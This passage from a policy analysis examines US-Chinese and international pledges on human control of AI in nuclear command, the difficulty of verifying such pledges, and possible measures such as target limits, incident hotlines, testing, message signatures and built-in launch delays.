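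The most important word in the table is "informing", because it extends the joint paper to at least some of the warning and intelligence analysis that informs a decision. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision itself. Under their statement, software could detect an attack, judge it genuine and draft the responses, as long as a president chose one. Even the joint paper would not have prevented a mistake like the false report on the Chinese ship, because a human analyst was involved from the start.

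The American promise of human control may have become narrower. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised one "in all cases" but dropped the phrase about critical actions. A single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording, though the change could also be merely editorial.

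Under Congress's defence authorisation act for 2025, AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers sending and carrying out an order, but not the advice the president receives beforehand. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, wants Congress to go further and write human-in-the-loop requirements for military AI into law, building on a framework drafted by the legislator Elissa Slotkin.

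AI is also being introduced into nuclear command for tasks that these promises do not clearly cover. Scharre and Depp mention the Pentagon's work on AI to defend its nuclear networks against cyberattack. If such a program misclassified ordinary traffic as an intrusion and closed a link, it could cut off contact with a missile unit during a crisis, even though no one had delegated a nuclear decision to a machine.

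The United Nations has not filled the gap. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI by 159 votes to two, with Russia and North Korea against. In its reply to the resolution, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" or "explainability" into international agreements, because they have no clear legal definition. The complaint is fair, although "a decisive role" is no clearer. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee approved a text on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it, although each has separately promised human control.

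North Korea, by contrast, passed a law in 2022 that requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. Officers with standing orders could carry out the strike, since the law does not say that a computer would launch the missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

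### The summits of September and November 2026

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

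The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in a television interview that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the agreement from the interview, including that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

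This is wider than the Lima statement because it includes conventional war. But inadvertent escalation begins with an act that the side taking it considers routine, so the word "major" excludes much of what matters. A side that orders a drone strike on one radar, for example, may not consider it a major operation. "Involved" is also a low standard. American officers prepared the boarding of the Chinese ship, and people took part in the strike on the school at Minab, so neither act would have broken the agreement.

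Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

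### Why human control is hard to verify

Arms control inspectors usually check objects. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same result. Human control has no such physical sign, because whether a person really decides depends on the software, the orders and the time available. A pledge of human control also applies to a situation that may never arise.

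Suppose China lets American inspectors into a missile command post to confirm that an officer must approve every launch. They read the program and see that it waits for the officer's code before it sends an order. They can also record the program's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on their next visit to check that the program is the same. But they cannot tell what ran between the visits, or what runs in command posts they have never seen. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of release. If a system changed its model every month, inspectors who came twice a year would miss ten of the 12 versions.

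The program might also have a setting for what happens if the officer does not answer within five minutes: "wait" leaves the decision to a person, while "send" launches the missiles unless someone intervenes. The screens, cables and missiles are identical either way, and the setting can be changed in a few seconds. A satellite photograph could not reveal it, just as a photograph of a Patriot battery would not show whether it was in automatic mode.

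To find the setting, inspectors have to learn how a launch order travels and perhaps which faults would stop it. China would have good reason to refuse. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, most teams that had a secret way to disable their neighbour's nuclear forces used it once the neighbour invaded. An inspection that gave Washington a way to disable China's nuclear forces could do more harm than the automation it was meant to rule out.

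A learned model makes this problem worse. Access to it would help an adversary look for inputs that fool it, but would not show how it would behave in a real crisis. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for interpreting neural networks are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Even if inspectors are sure that an officer must enter a code, the officer may have only 90 seconds and one screen to work with, and may be used to agreeing with the machine. An officer who approved all 200 recommendations in past exercises might have checked every one or none. Planting wrong recommendations would help to show which, but the test would need many of them. An officer who caught all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about one in seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A government could run such tests on its own officers but would be unlikely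 to let a rival watch, because the rival would learn which errors get through.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements to restrict AI are hard to verify and recommends that states also limit themselves. There is a reasonable case for trusting some of these limits, because a state gains nothing from letting a computer start a nuclear war by mistake, and a public promise gives its officers a reason to object if someone proposes automation.

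Past promises without inspection give little reassurance, though. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no provision for inspections, and secretly built a huge programme to make such weapons. It also secretly built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders died. Leaders who fear a disarming strike have the strongest reason to automate retaliation, so their promises of human control matter most and are the least reliable.

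### Limits on targets

States can adopt some measures without inspecting a rival's software, because the rival can observe the result or because a state benefits from acting alone. An agreement not to attack certain targets would interrupt the third step in the causal chain, in which conventional attacks hit systems that also serve nuclear forces. Posen favoured such restraint towards Soviet missile submarines. In 2021 Acton and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment proposed keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites, including those that warn of missile attack. Radars and telescopes could detect a satellite that came too close, whether a person or a program was steering it.

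India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material, but it does not mention airbases or military command posts. Extending it to command posts would have drawbacks. A list of buried headquarters would show the enemy where to aim if the agreement collapsed, and a government could shelter conventional forces at protected sites. An attacker would also have to spare a headquarters shared by nuclear and conventional forces, even if it was directing missiles at the attacker's bases. Warning satellites and large radars are easier to protect this way because they are already hard to hide.

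Separating nuclear from conventional forces would break the same link without relying on the enemy's promise. China already keeps some of its forces apart, which partly reassured Cunningham and Fravel. Complete separation would require extra satellites, communications and command posts, and probably take many years. It would also make nuclear units easier to recognise, which would help an enemy that wanted to disarm them.

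An easier option is to build the limit into targeting software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by its director Daryl Kimball, proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. For example, the software could withhold any site with a suspected nuclear role until a senior officer had cleared it. A state could do this alone, though it would lose some targets while the officer decided. The firebreak would also depend on an accurate database, and at Minab an old record may have led to a school being targeted.

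### Hotlines and notices of incidents

A hotline could help at the sixth link, where leaders mistake a conventional campaign for the start of a disarming strike. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version could cover a failure of warning software or a drone off course. The sender would have to admit a weakness, and the receiver might suspect a lie, but some claims are easy to check. For example, if Beijing reported that a single drone had strayed, Washington could see whether others followed it.

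The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on may be intended mainly for incidents involving commercial systems, since CBS News links the phrase "AI-related incidents" to unexpected behaviour by OpenAI's models. A channel also helps only if both sides use it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In March 2022, India took two days to publicly explain its stray missile, even though it had a military hotline with Pakistan.

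### Testing and labelling

Testing applies to the fifth link, where commanders act on information they cannot check. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could make missile warning more reliable. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Another program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or spot a faulty sensor from its unusual readings.

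Engineers can test such tools fairly well, because they have recordings of many real launches and can add simulated faults and reflections. A filter that removes more false alarms may also remove more real ones, so they would have to measure both kinds of error. It is much harder to test whether the software can judge what a launch means. Agahi points out that such a judgment requires political and military context, and the Arms Control Association notes that no current simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis. Proper testing would also take time, which Hegseth's strategy treats as a drawback.

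Labels on AI-made intelligence reports would help at the same link if they showed which sources a person had read, though this would take up some of the time that AI saves. Outside the intelligence agencies, labels would do little against deliberate forgery, since a forger would leave them off. It would be better to mark genuine messages with digital signatures. A government signs an announcement with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. A hacker who took over the Karachi port's account could post a false report of damage but could not sign it without also stealing the key. Signatures cannot show that a government is telling the truth, so they would not have exposed Pakistan's denial of its attack on 7 May 2025.

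### Built-in delay

Delay could help most at the seventh link, where leaders decide that waiting is more dangerous than firing. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates have asked these states to "increase decision-making timelines" and to adopt a two-person rule for any decision to use nuclear force. In the United States, a two-person rule would end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

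Suppose two officials must both approve a launch, and each would wrongly approve one in ten false alarms. If their errors were independent, both would approve one in a hundred. If both relied on the same AI summary, they could both approve close to one in ten. The two-person rule would therefore work better if the second official saw the sensor data or heard from different analysts.

A rival could check a physical delay more easily than one written into software. If a state stored its warheads away from its missiles, inspectors could use a radiation detector, much as they did with the SS-25, to confirm that a missile carried none. The delay would be the time needed to move and attach the warheads. In a crisis, though, the side that began first would have usable weapons sooner, and its preparations would look like the start of an attack.

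A launch delay would also burden China more than the United States. The United States could delay launching its land-based missiles and still retaliate from submarines that are very hard to find. China would be much less able to rely on its noisier submarines or its missiles in silos, so Beijing would probably want limits on American counterforce weapons before accepting a delay.
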